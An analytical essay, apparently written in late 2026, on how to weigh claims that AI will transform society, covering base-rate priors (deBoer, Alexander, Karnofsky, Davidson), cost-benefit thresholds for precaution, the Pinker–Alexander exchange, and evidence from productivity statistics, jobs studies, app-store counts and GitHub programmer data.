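The effect on AI as a whole seems to have been much smaller. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, only about a month after the date it had planned for the shelved model. The AI Futures Project (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or less than half a day for each week of delay.

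The model of the five companies suggests why one company's delay might achieve little. If one of the five stops spending, the chance of a powerful AI falls from 30% to 25%, and each of the others still has good reason to continue. If a law stopped all five, the chance would return to 5%, and three of them would not want to start again. So if one company's delay has little effect, that is weak evidence about what a law or an international agreement could do.

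The estimate of two to three days also has limits. It comes from a forecasting model from a group that expects AI to advance quickly, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay. It covers only the date when dangerous capabilities arrive, but Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. Six more weeks of that work could make the next model safer even if the date hardly moved.

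A reader might conclude from the figure that slowing down is useless, and a company might cite it as a reason not to try. Another reader could take it as an argument for rules that cover every company at once. No government has yet imposed a delay on all the leading developers, so the experience of 2026 doesn't show which reader is right.

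## Where the burden of proof lies

Suppose campaigners ask a government to make every leading AI company delay its next model. Ministers have to judge how likely AI is to transform society and how likely that would have to be to justify a delay.

### One lifetime in 300,000 years

Before looking at any details of AI, a person can ask how often revolutions happen. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer answers with simple arithmetic. In cosmology, the Copernican principle holds that humans don't observe the universe from a privileged position. deBoer thinks commentators should likewise assume that they aren't living at a particularly important time.

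DeBoer's main target is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to change the world soon. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer assumes they will last another 50,000. If Harari lives for 100 years, his life will cover about 0.03% of those 300,000 years (deBoer printed 0.33% by mistake). It would be quite a coincidence if the most important period in human history fell within his lifetime, and deBoer adds that people naturally overrate their own times. Someone who started with a probability of 0.03%, or about one in 3,000, would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 to think the claim as likely as not.

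But Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, points out that this arithmetic treats every year as equally likely to bring a revolution. That is reasonable for asteroid strikes, which human activity doesn't affect, but not for inventions, since nobody could have built a nuclear weapon in 184,500 BC. Alexander thinks humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether a warning of American missiles was real. DeBoer was alive then, although his arithmetic gives only about a one-in-3,000 chance that the event would fall in his lifetime.

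Alexander's other example is weaker. He says the biggest climate shock of the past 300,000 years is also happening now, but admits in a note that a larger one took place 130,000 years ago, though it was spread over several thousand years.

He then considers other ways to spread the chance of a revolution across history, with very different results:

| What a person counts | Share that falls in one lifetime |
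|---|---|
| Years | 0.03% |
| People | 7% |
| Growth in world output, in dollars | 66% |
| Growth in world output, in proportional terms | 20% |
| Growth in productivity, in absolute terms | 35% |
| Growth in productivity, in proportional terms | 15% |

The 7% is the share of all humans ever born who are alive today. deBoer also cites this figure, as evidence that the present is less crowded than people imagine. The growth figures are Alexander's rough estimates for the years since deBoer's birth, when annual world output rose from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion. The largest figure in the table is about 2,000 times the smallest.

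Counting people makes sense for a question such as whether the greatest playwright in history is alive today, since each person born could be that playwright. For inventions, Alexander prefers to measure proportional growth. An advance that raises a harvest from 10 bushels to 100 matters more than one that raises it from 10,000 to 10,100, even though the first adds 90 bushels and the second adds 100.

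On this basis, he estimates a 15% chance that the most important technological advance so far falls in deBoer's lifetime. He doubles this to about 30% for another change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, because two such changes have already happened. This is a more modest claim, since more than one period can contain a change of that size. The same doubling would raise deBoer's 0.03% to 0.07%.

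### Whether growth is the right thing to count

Counting growth is more sensible than counting years, but Alexander's figures also depend on debatable choices. World output has tripled in deBoer's lifetime. That is 20% of all proportional growth only if output has tripled five times, which would make today's economy 243 times its original size. But if five million people lived just before the invention of farming, each on $400 worth of goods a year, world output was $2 billion. It has since tripled about ten times, so deBoer's lifetime contains about 10% of the growth. An earlier starting point would probably lower the 15% figure for productivity too.

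Growth also tends to follow a technological revolution, sometimes by decades, as it did with steam. Much of the growth since the 1980s may be a late result of the industrial revolution, as poorer countries adopted machines that richer ones already had. If so, that growth is a poor measure of how many chances there have been for a new revolution.

Finally, Alexander's figures describe the past. They apply to the next 40 years only if those years bring as much proportional growth. deBoer would doubt that, because he thinks progress slowed sharply about 50 years ago.

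Alexander acknowledges that a different framing could change his results by a factor of two or three. That might lower 30% to 10%, but no reasonable adjustment would bring it anywhere near 0.03%.

The choice of what to count has such a large effect because it implies a theory of what causes revolutions. Counting years means assuming that a century of hunting and gathering offers as many chances of a revolution as a century of industrial research. That assumption is hard to defend, even though deBoer presents his principle as the cautious starting point.

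His remark about psychology is more useful. If people in every generation overrate their own times, the fact that many people call the present special is weak evidence that it is.

Good evidence can quickly outweigh even a very low prior. Alexander notes that a person's chance of being born in Los Angeles is 0.05%, but someone who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. A reader of deBoer's essay made a similar point about a passenger who knows that plane crashes are extremely rare but has just watched a wing come off.

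Alexander is more cautious about human extinction. If humanity ended tomorrow, 7% of all the people who had ever lived would have been alive at the time, so living to see the end wouldn't be an absurd coincidence. He says he doesn't know how to calculate the probability that humanity will end soon, which is a different quantity from that 7%.

### How unusual this century is

Karnofsky once had doubts much like deBoer's. He had suggested a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in human history, although there may be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all. He then made the claim more specific by asking when people will launch a stable civilisation across the galaxy. If there is a 10% chance that this happens in the next 10,000 years, the average chance for each century is one in 1,000. To raise that to 15%, he would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180,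 or about 430 to reach 30%.

Karnofsky accepts that this is still a real burden, but he thinks much of the evidence is available before anyone examines AI. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in the rest of history combined, and it can't keep growing at its current rate for more than about another 80 centuries. These facts suggest that the present is unusual, but they don't favour this century over the last one or point to AI in particular.

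Karnofsky also considers the objection that the world economy doesn't change as fast as his forecasts require. The AI he has in mind might bring growth of 100% a year or more. Growth has mostly sped up over the whole of economic history, and one projection of that trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky doesn't treat this as a forecast, because steady growth over the past 200 years may mean that the trend has changed. He agrees that the objection is a good reason to be sceptical of predictions that AI will transform the world by 2036.

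### A prior from 64 years of failure

Another way to set a prior is to count how long people have been trying. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, does this for AGI, which he defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort researchers have made and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what this person should expect in 2021.

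The simplest method is a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days, and his answer was (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). Applied to 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 65/66 chance of another year without it, and so a 1/66 chance that it arrives next year. The chance that it arrives within the next 16 years is about 20%.

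This is too high, because Laplace's rule starts with a 50% chance of success on the very first attempt. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, by this rule, the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 should have expected a 91% chance of AGI within ten years.

Davidson replaces the 50% with a lower figure. If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in *X*, then in the basic version of his method the chance after *n* years of failure is 1 in *X* + *n*. For example, a chance of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 200 after 100 failures. The chance of success at some point in the next *m* years is

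*m* / (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1)

To choose *X*, Davidson looks at other cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His central choice is 300. After 64 years of failure, the chance of failing again is 363/364 in the next year, 364/365 in the year after, and so on up to 378/379. Multiplying these 16 fractions gives a 363/379 chance of failing in all 16 years, so the chance of success by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

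The 64 years of failure make surprisingly little difference, so "they've been trying for decades" is not a strong argument by itself. Without those years, the chance of success in 16 years would have been 16/315, or about 5%. The choice of *X* matters much more, since an *X* of 100 gives 9% and an *X* of 1,000 gives 1.5%. Davidson concludes that a probability much below 5% mostly reflects a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

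Counting years has a weakness here too, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960, and they have far more powerful computers. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation twice, first counting each 1% increase in researchers' total work as one attempt, then each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. Both were growing so fast that the 16 years to 2036 would contain an unusually large number of attempts. The central estimate rises to 8% when he counts researchers' work and to 15% when he counts computing power.

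He gives each of the three measures a weight of 30%, and puts the remaining 10% on the possibility that nobody can build AGI. A simple weighted average is

(0.3 × 4%) + (0.3 × 8%) + (0.3 × 15%) = 8.1%

Davidson's full calculation also allows for a later starting date and adjusts the weights for how well each measure fits the failures so far, but the result is still about 8%. Other choices he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%.

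He set the weights by intuition. A commenter under the forum copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls the whole method useless because a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* would rather count the people interested in the question, which would bring the expected date closer. But there is no obvious reason the number of people discussing a technology should determine when it works.

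Still, Davidson's three measures differ by only a factor of four, compared with 2,000 in the dispute between deBoer and Alexander. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the method as most valuable for checking detailed models of AI progress, which may all share the same mistakes.

The method deliberately leaves out how capable AI has become, so an estimate for today has to add that evidence. A likelihood ratio of 11.5 would raise 8% to 50%, and six independent results with a ratio of 1.5 each would almost reach it when multiplied together. That is much lower than the ratio of 3,000 that follows from deBoer's arithmetic. However, the 8% covers only capability and allows no time for AI to spread.

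### What believers in transformation have to show

Fisher and Severini think the burden on people who expect a transformation is much heavier than most experts and members of the public realise. In their view, anyone who believes that AGI is coming has to defend three claims:

- Intelligence that isn't biological is possible, and people could recognise it.
- History follows much the same pattern over the long term.
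- Technology will continue to progress exponentially.

Anyone who calls the transformation inevitable has to be certain of all three.

An argument that depends on several claims becomes less likely to hold with each one added. If three independent claims each have a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 34%. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a harsher version of this complaint about fears that AI will destroy humanity. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that people with these fears make a couple of assumptions and then throw in "one dubious assumption after another".

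But this multiplication only matters if the conclusion needs every claim. An insurer can replace staff with a program that handles claims accurately, whether or not philosophers would call the program intelligent. Technology also only has to progress far enough, not exponentially forever. Davidson's calculation includes a 10% chance that AGI is impossible but doesn't assume that progress is exponential. The burden that Fisher and Severini describe is therefore fair for people who say that AI will inevitably transform everything, but too heavy for those who give it a 20% chance.

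Sceptics also have to defend their assumptions. Fisher and Severini describe how Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of exponential forecasts, argued that growth usually follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%, but it is now about 92% in the United States and still rising. Modis had presented his figure as only a rough idea, but the example shows that predicting that growth will level off is of little use unless the forecaster also knows when.

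A better argument for the sceptics is that new ideas seem to be getting harder to find. Fisher and Severini cite work suggesting that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. If so, the world would need to double its number of researchers every 13 years to keep up the same rate of discovery. AI systems might do the extra work, but believers have to show how much of it AI can do.

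### Pinker and Alexander's open letters

In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about whether AI could destroy humanity. The claim that it could is larger than a claim of transformation, since AI could transform the world without killing anyone. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate but repeated that most "doomer" scenarios are "preposterous". His first example was an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses human bodies as raw material.

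Pinker also objects to treating intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to humans to superintelligent machines. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only the common-sense idea that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argues that if each generation of models is more intelligent than the last, a later one will exceed humans. He agrees that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling reason to think it will do so at any particular point, such as just below the human level. He reminds Pinker of their 2022 discussion of problems that GPT-3 had failed, such as adding one trophy to two others on a table. Four years later, an AI system solved the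 Navier–Stokes problem.

Pinker and Alexander in effect each put the burden of proof on the other. Pinker expects people who warn of extinction to describe a realistic way it could happen. Alexander expects people who think a long trend will stop to explain why it would stop at a convenient place.

The record since 2022 favours Alexander on capability. But if we don't know where progress will level off, we can conclude only that the limit could be high. Pinker's point about experiments also suggests a limit on speed, because even an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a doctor has to wait for patients in a trial to recover. An AI's ability to solve a famous mathematical problem is also very weak evidence that it would kill people. Alexander has to support that claim with other evidence, such as how AI systems behave when their goals conflict with their instructions.

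Pinker's attack on the scenarios also has a gap, because any detailed story about the future is improbable, including stories that end well. If there were 50 different ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and each had a 0.4% chance of being the one that happened, the total risk would be 20%. A critic could call each one far-fetched and still be wrong to feel safe. By the same logic, Alexander's side has to give some reason to think that the small chances add up to a large one, rather than just say that there must be many ways.

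### How probable is probable enough

A government doesn't have to settle this dispute before it acts. Let *p* be the probability that some harm is coming, *C* the cost of a precaution, and *L* the loss that the precaution would avert if the harm came. The government pays *C* in any case, and on average it saves *p* × *L*. The precaution is therefore worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or

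*p* > *C* / *L*

In a hypothetical region, 20,000 people work in call centres, and a retraining programme would cost $30 million. If AI replaces most of these workers within five years, the programme would save $200 million in unemployment benefits and lost taxes. It is therefore worth funding if the chance of this happening is above 30/200, or 15%. An official who thinks there is a 25% chance of mass redundancies should start the programme, even though the redundancies probably won't happen. If the programme would save only $50 million, the threshold would be 60% and the same official should reject it.

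In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner similarly argued that how much evidence people should demand before accepting a scientific hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer has to be much surer that a medicine doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the danger of such mistakes "inductive risk". Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Jeffrey's approach suits early claims about technology, since a hospital, a school and an army may need to act on the same forecast at very different levels of probability.

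Many people distrust the probabilities themselves. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of dealing with a complicated question about human survival by making up a number. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. Pinker describes such estimates as "moods with decimal points", as quoted in Robbins's (2026) satirical summary of the exchange, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*.

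Pinker is right that nobody can measure this probability the way an insurer measures the risk of a house fire. But an estimate only needs to be precise if it is close to the threshold for acting. If a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 1%, it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 20% or 33%.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe outcome. A government that would act on a 1% risk can doubt that estimate and still have reason to act, unless it thinks 10% is more than ten times too high.

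### The evidence dilemma

Governments can also wait for better evidence, but the *International AI Safety Report*, written by a panel of experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Measures introduced early may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but by the time stronger evidence arrives, it may be too late to prepare.

In the call-centre example, the choice between acting now and waiting depends on how much a late start would still save. With a 25% chance of mass redundancies, starting the programme now has an expected benefit of 25% of $200 million minus the $30 million cost, or $20 million. Suppose the official can instead wait a year, find out for certain whether the redundancies are coming, and pay for the programme only if they are. If a late start would still save $150 million, waiting has an expected benefit of 25% of $120 million, or $30 million, so the official should wait. If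 it would save only $80 million, the expected benefit of waiting falls to $12.5 million, and the official should act now.

So people who want to wait have to show that useful evidence will arrive soon and that a late response will still work. In the example, the official learns everything within a year, which is an optimistic assumption. With AI, there may be more benchmark results after a year but still no agreement about what they mean.

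*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post by a Finnish critic of AI forecasts, attacks the idea of the dilemma. It criticizes the report for using phrases such as "impending risk" while admitting that the evidence is limited. It also objects to basing policy on stories about the future and on models with made-up numbers, and calls for rigorous studies that other researchers have confirmed. The critic supports general emergency preparation, which Finland already carries out and which would help in many kinds of crisis, but thinks drastic measures aimed at AI need much more evidence.

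This departs from the threshold less than it seems to, because the probability required depends on the measure. General preparation takes little sacrifice and would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless, so it is worthwhile even when the probability of harm is very low. Drastic measures demand much more sacrifice, so they are justified only when that probability is higher.

A commenter replied that keeping the status quo is also a decision, and that people without rigorous evidence still have to choose. The author answered that money not spent on AI could go to causes with proven benefits. This is fair, because *C* should include whatever else the money could have achieved. But the commenter observed that strong evidence for one programme doesn't prove it is better than another whose effects are uncertain. It is reasonable to reduce an uncertain estimate before comparing it with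 a reliable one, but not to treat it as zero.

Academics have had a similar dispute. Stephen Casper and two co-authors argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands for very strong evidence can lead governments to neglect some risks. They noted that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used such demands to delay regulation. In *Science* the same year, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues were more favourable to evidence-based policy, but also argued that policy should help produce evidence.

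The two groups agree about this more than their titles suggest. Requiring companies to report accidents, or to let outsiders test their models, costs far less than stopping a project. These rules can therefore pass the test even when the probability is low, and they let a government make a more expensive decision sooner. They also shift the burden of supplying evidence to companies, which know most about their own models. An outsider can't reasonably be asked to prove a danger with data that only the company holds.

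### When the possible loss is enormous

The threshold gives strange results when people claim that the loss could be almost unlimited. If we value each of the world's eight billion lives at $10 million, human extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A $10 billion precaution that was certain to prevent it would be worth taking if the chance of extinction were greater than one in eight million. Counting all the people who might live in the future lowers the threshold further. An advocate could then justify the precaution with hardly any evidence by claiming a large enough loss.

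This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. One reply is that precautions can also cause harm. A law that delays AI might prevent a catastrophe, or it might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a terrible pandemic. When the chances are as small as one in eight million, nobody can tell which is larger, so nobody knows whether the precaution raises or lowers the risk of extinction.

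The argument also supports too many claims at once. If 1,000 groups each described a different way for humanity to end and asked for $10 billion, the total would be $10 trillion. A government couldn't pay them all, so it would still have to compare the probabilities. A bigger claim also doesn't deserve the same prior probability as a smaller one. Adding a few words to a story can raise the stakes a thousandfold without giving anyone a reason to think the story is true.

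Some people treat uncertainty as a reason not to worry. Commenters on *Response to Tyler Cowen*, a reply to the economist's essay on AI risk, call this the "safe uncertainty fallacy". If nobody has any idea how dangerous AI is, people who are sure it is safe should become more worried, and those who are sure of disaster should become less certain.

Most researchers who worry about AI don't rely on tiny probabilities. A 10% chance of extinction would be much higher than the risks people normally insure against, and they don't need an unusual theory to take it seriously. But the formula counts only the loss that a particular precaution would avert, and few precautions would remove the whole danger. A law that reduced the risk from 10% to 9.9% would be worth a great deal, but its supporters would still have to show that it reduced the risk at all, and they can't do that by pointing out how bad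 extinction would be.

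## What the effects visible by late 2026 show

ChatGPT has been available for four years, long enough for economists to look for its effects in productivity, employment and the number of new apps. If they find little, that counts against an early claim about AI, but how much depends on what was promised.

### What missing effects can prove

Suppose, to use invented figures, that someone gives AI a 30% chance of being transformative and then sees no large effect. If a slow revolution would still look like this 90% of the time, and a world with no revolution on the way would look like this 98% of the time, the new probability is

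(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.270 / 0.956 ≈ 28%

Belief has fallen by only two percentage points. But if the claim promised rapid change, and a rapid revolution would look like this only 20% of the time, the result is very different:

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.060 / 0.746 ≈ 8%

The bystander standard is therefore a much better test of claims about speed than of claims about eventual size.

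Most people who expect a transformation aren't sure how fast it will be. Suppose the 30% consists of a 10% chance of a rapid revolution and a 20% chance of a slow one. After the same uneventful years, the chance of a rapid revolution falls to about 2% and the chance of a slow one stays at about 20%, so the total falls to about 23%. An advocate who used to expect rapid change and now expects slow change may be reasoning correctly, but the total has to fall too, so someone who moves all ten points from rapid to slow and still says 30% has ignored the evidence.

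It is also inconsistent to treat an effect as proof when it appears and as irrelevant when it doesn't. Yudkowsky explains in an essay on Read the Sequences that today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the slow example, there was a 4.4% chance of seeing a large effect, which would have raised the probability to 68%, and a 95.6% chance of seeing none, which lowers it to 28%. The weighted average is 30%. So anyone who would count a productivity boom as evidence of the AI revolution has to become slightly less confident after each year without one.

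Not finding an effect is weak evidence against it if the search would probably have missed it. In a paper on absent evidence, the philosopher Elliott Sober gives the example of a fishing net with ten-inch holes. Catching no small fish with that net is no evidence that the lake has none. National statistics can similarly miss any effect smaller than their usual ups and downs.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to judging missing evidence by probability alone. Scientists who study the distant past often draw conclusions from missing evidence even though they had little chance of finding any. Brewer thinks this is justified when it leads them to investigate the other assumptions behind a hypothesis. With AI, one such assumption is that a firm will produce more if its workers finish tasks faster. Researchers can check this directly, and they have done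 so most thoroughly in the software industry.

### Productivity and investment

Output per hour of work at American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Productivity Institute calculates that the same measure grew by an average of 2.0% a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2025, so growth in the latest year was very close to the recent average.

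The quarterly figure looks much more impressive. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, and that the bureau's release gave no further detail on the causes. Manufacturing productivity rose by only 0.3%.

But quarterly figures jump around a lot. In the third quarter of 2025, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), but it was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. Revisions can also be large. In September 2026 the bureau put second-quarter growth at 1.4%, but by November it had revised the figure to 2.1%, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026).

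Journalists sometimes credit AI when productivity grows quickly in a quarter. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the 4.9% growth to heavy business investment in AI. The investment and the growth were both real, but their happening together doesn't show that one caused the other.

To find AI's contribution, economists would need to know how fast productivity would have grown without it, which the published figure doesn't show. If productivity would have grown 2.0% anyway, AI added almost nothing over the latest year. If growth would otherwise have slowed to 1.5%, AI added 0.6 percentage points, which would be a large contribution for a single technology.

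Even a fairly important effect could be hard to see. Suppose AI raises output per hour by 1% over two years, which adds about half a percentage point to growth each year. Year-over-year growth rose from 1.9% in the third quarter of 2025 to 2.8% in the fourth, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so an ordinary change from one quarter to the next was almost twice as large as the effect. A 10% increase from AI in the past year, however, would have been obvious. The 2.1% figure is therefore strong evidence against predictions of a jump that large by 2026, but very weak evidence against a forecast for 2045.

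Investment in AI is much easier to see. Anyone who lives near a new data centre, a building full of the computers that run AI models, can watch it being built. This literally meets the bystander standard, but a data centre is an input that people build because they expect it to be useful later.

Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, makes this distinction easy to miss because it includes investment. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data centre, $600 million of it on imported chips and $400 million on American builders and suppliers. American GDP rises by $400 million that year, even if the computers never do anything useful. So strong GDP growth during a building boom can show that companies are spending heavily on AI, but evidence that their customers benefit has to come from other data.

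### Use and profits

Survey estimates of how many people use AI can differ by a factor of two. In August 2025, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) reported that an academic survey put daily use of generative AI at work in the United States at about 15%, while the polling company Gallup put it at 8%. Gallup's figure had doubled to 16% by the third quarter of 2026. The rise is better evidence than either survey's estimate of the level, because a company that asks similar questions each time will tend to make similar errors, which distort the change less than the level.

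Spending is another sign that people find the products useful. ChatGPT overtook TikTok as the world's highest-earning app in the third quarter of 2026, according to estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported by 吳 (2026) in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*. Revenue from generative AI apps rose by 103% in a year. However, total revenue doesn't distinguish between people who pay for help with homework and people who use the product to run a business.

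In a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey published in August 2026, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This suggests that the benefits are not spreading quickly from firm to firm, but it is less informative about how large they are. If the same 37 firms out of 100 saved 1% of their costs one year and 3% the next, the share would not change.

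A technology can also bring a real improvement without raising profit. If every accounting firm in a town uses AI to halve the time a tax return takes, competition may force them all to cut their prices. Their customers would be better off, but the firms might truthfully report no effect on profit. Managers who do report an effect are usually estimating it, since few have a similar company without AI to compare with their own.

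### Jobs

Some of the best-known studies of AI and jobs found very different effects because they looked at different groups of workers. In August 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimated from American payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to employment in less exposed occupations. They compared workers within the same firms, so trouble at particular companies doesn't explain the gap. But other changes, such as technology companies cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic, could still have affected young programmers more than other young workers.

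In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than about 2%. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale, which tracks how quickly Americans are moving between occupations, found no clear disruption.

These results can all be true. Suppose young workers in exposed occupations make up 2% of all employees. If their employment falls by 13%, total employment falls by only about 0.3%, and by less if older workers take some of the jobs. The drop would be hard to see in national totals, but a graduate looking for a first job as a programmer might notice it immediately. All three studies date from 2025, before the most capable AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had spread through offices. They are therefore much better evidence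 of how chatbots affected employment in their first three years than of how agents will affect it.

### The missing flood of apps

Software is a good place to look for early effects because programmers adopted AI sooner than most workers and outsiders can count what they publish. In September 2025 the programmer Mike Judge checked figures for new software to test claims that AI had made programmers extraordinarily productive. He argued that if the claims were true, there should be a flood of "shovelware", meaning cheap and hastily made software, including "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", an online shop for computer games (quoted in Santo, 2026, *The shovelware cometh*). He found no such flood.

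Judge had also timed his own work with and without AI. In a passage quoted in jmason.ie's *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025), he reported that AI had slowed him by a median of 21%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and he would have needed another four months of data to learn whether AI was helping him. But he could already rule out the doubling of speed that some enthusiasts described.

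This was a much better way to apply the bystander standard than a general look around. Judge took a specific claim, worked out what should follow from it, and chose something that would change soon if the claim were true. The weakness was the period the data covered. In the same month, Searls (2025) objected in *I've got your shovelware right here* that much of Judge's data ended around March or April 2025, just as the coding tools were becoming useful.

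The amount of new software then rose sharply. By February 2026, Santo was reporting that "Show HN" posts, where programmers present their projects on Hacker News, had more than doubled in a year. The change was even clearer in Apple's App Store. According to Sensor Tower's estimates in The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), the number of new apps per year fell from a peak of about 890,000 in 2016 to 420,000 in 2022, then rose by 30% in 2025 to about 600,000. About 560,000 more appeared in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in the same period of 2025.

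These figures are uncertain because Sensor Tower doesn't have direct access to Apple's records, as MacStories' *App Store Chaos* points out. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) puts the 2016 peak at more than a million. But the difference between the two estimates is too small to explain a doubling within a year.

The timing and the accounts of people who made the apps suggest that AI caused much of the increase. Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago, had never made a mobile app until he used AI to build one for reading news. His next app, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took him about a week, and people have downloaded it 20,000 times. Anyone who in 2025 treated the lack of a surge in new apps as evidence against AI should treat the increase as evidence for it. But the increase supports the claim that AI helps people make more software,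 which is a much smaller claim than that AI will transform the world.

The number of new apps on the App Store doubled in the first half of 2026, but downloads grew by only 2%. In the third quarter, according to 吳, downloads from app stores worldwide grew by 0.1% and in-app spending by 4.4%.

Spending in particular is a poor measure of what AI-built apps have achieved. According to Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple says mobile gaming headwinds held App Store performance flat* (2026), Apple's finance chief said the App Store had performed much as it did a year earlier, and mentioned weak demand for mobile games and changes to its business model in some countries. Those problems could have hidden growth elsewhere. Many of the new apps may also earn money from advertising, which App Store spending doesn't include.

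### Where the extra code goes

The totals show a large gap between how much software is made and how much is used, but they don't show at what stage the gap arises. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, to see how far the gains from AI carried through from writing code to releasing it.

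Programmers save their work in small batches called commits. They submit larger sets of changes as "pull requests", which colleagues review before adding them to the project. They may later publish a numbered version of the software, called a release. Demirer and colleagues measured how commits, pull requests and releases changed after a programmer adopted AI. They compared each person with a similar programmer in the same week one year earlier, because someone who appeared not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately.

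Three kinds of tool came into use one after another. Autocomplete suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents take a task and work on it alone. The effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption were:

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
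| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

Lines of code are the least meaningful measure, since AI often writes more code than necessary. But the number of releases doesn't depend on the code's length, so the 30% increase in releases means people really are publishing software more often.

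Programmers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. Interactive AI agents raised them by 109%. The timing of adoption might therefore explain part of the increase from AI agents, but not most of it.

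Comparing 180% more coding activity with 30% more releases slightly exaggerates the gap. The 180% includes the work of autonomous agents, but the 30% leaves out any contribution they made to releases, because the researchers could not separate it. Excluding the agents' work, commits rose 145%, still almost five times the increase in releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of the work combines what arrives from the previous stage with human effort. In a simple form of it, where human effort stays fixed and every quantity starts at 1, their estimates give

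output = (0.75 × input⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. From that, the formula gives a 54% increase in the number of files changed, which is the next stage, and the researchers measured 51%. Even unlimited code from AI would increase the number of files changed by only 59%, because people would have no more time to decide what to do with the code. The gain shrinks further at each later stage, and after all five, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%.

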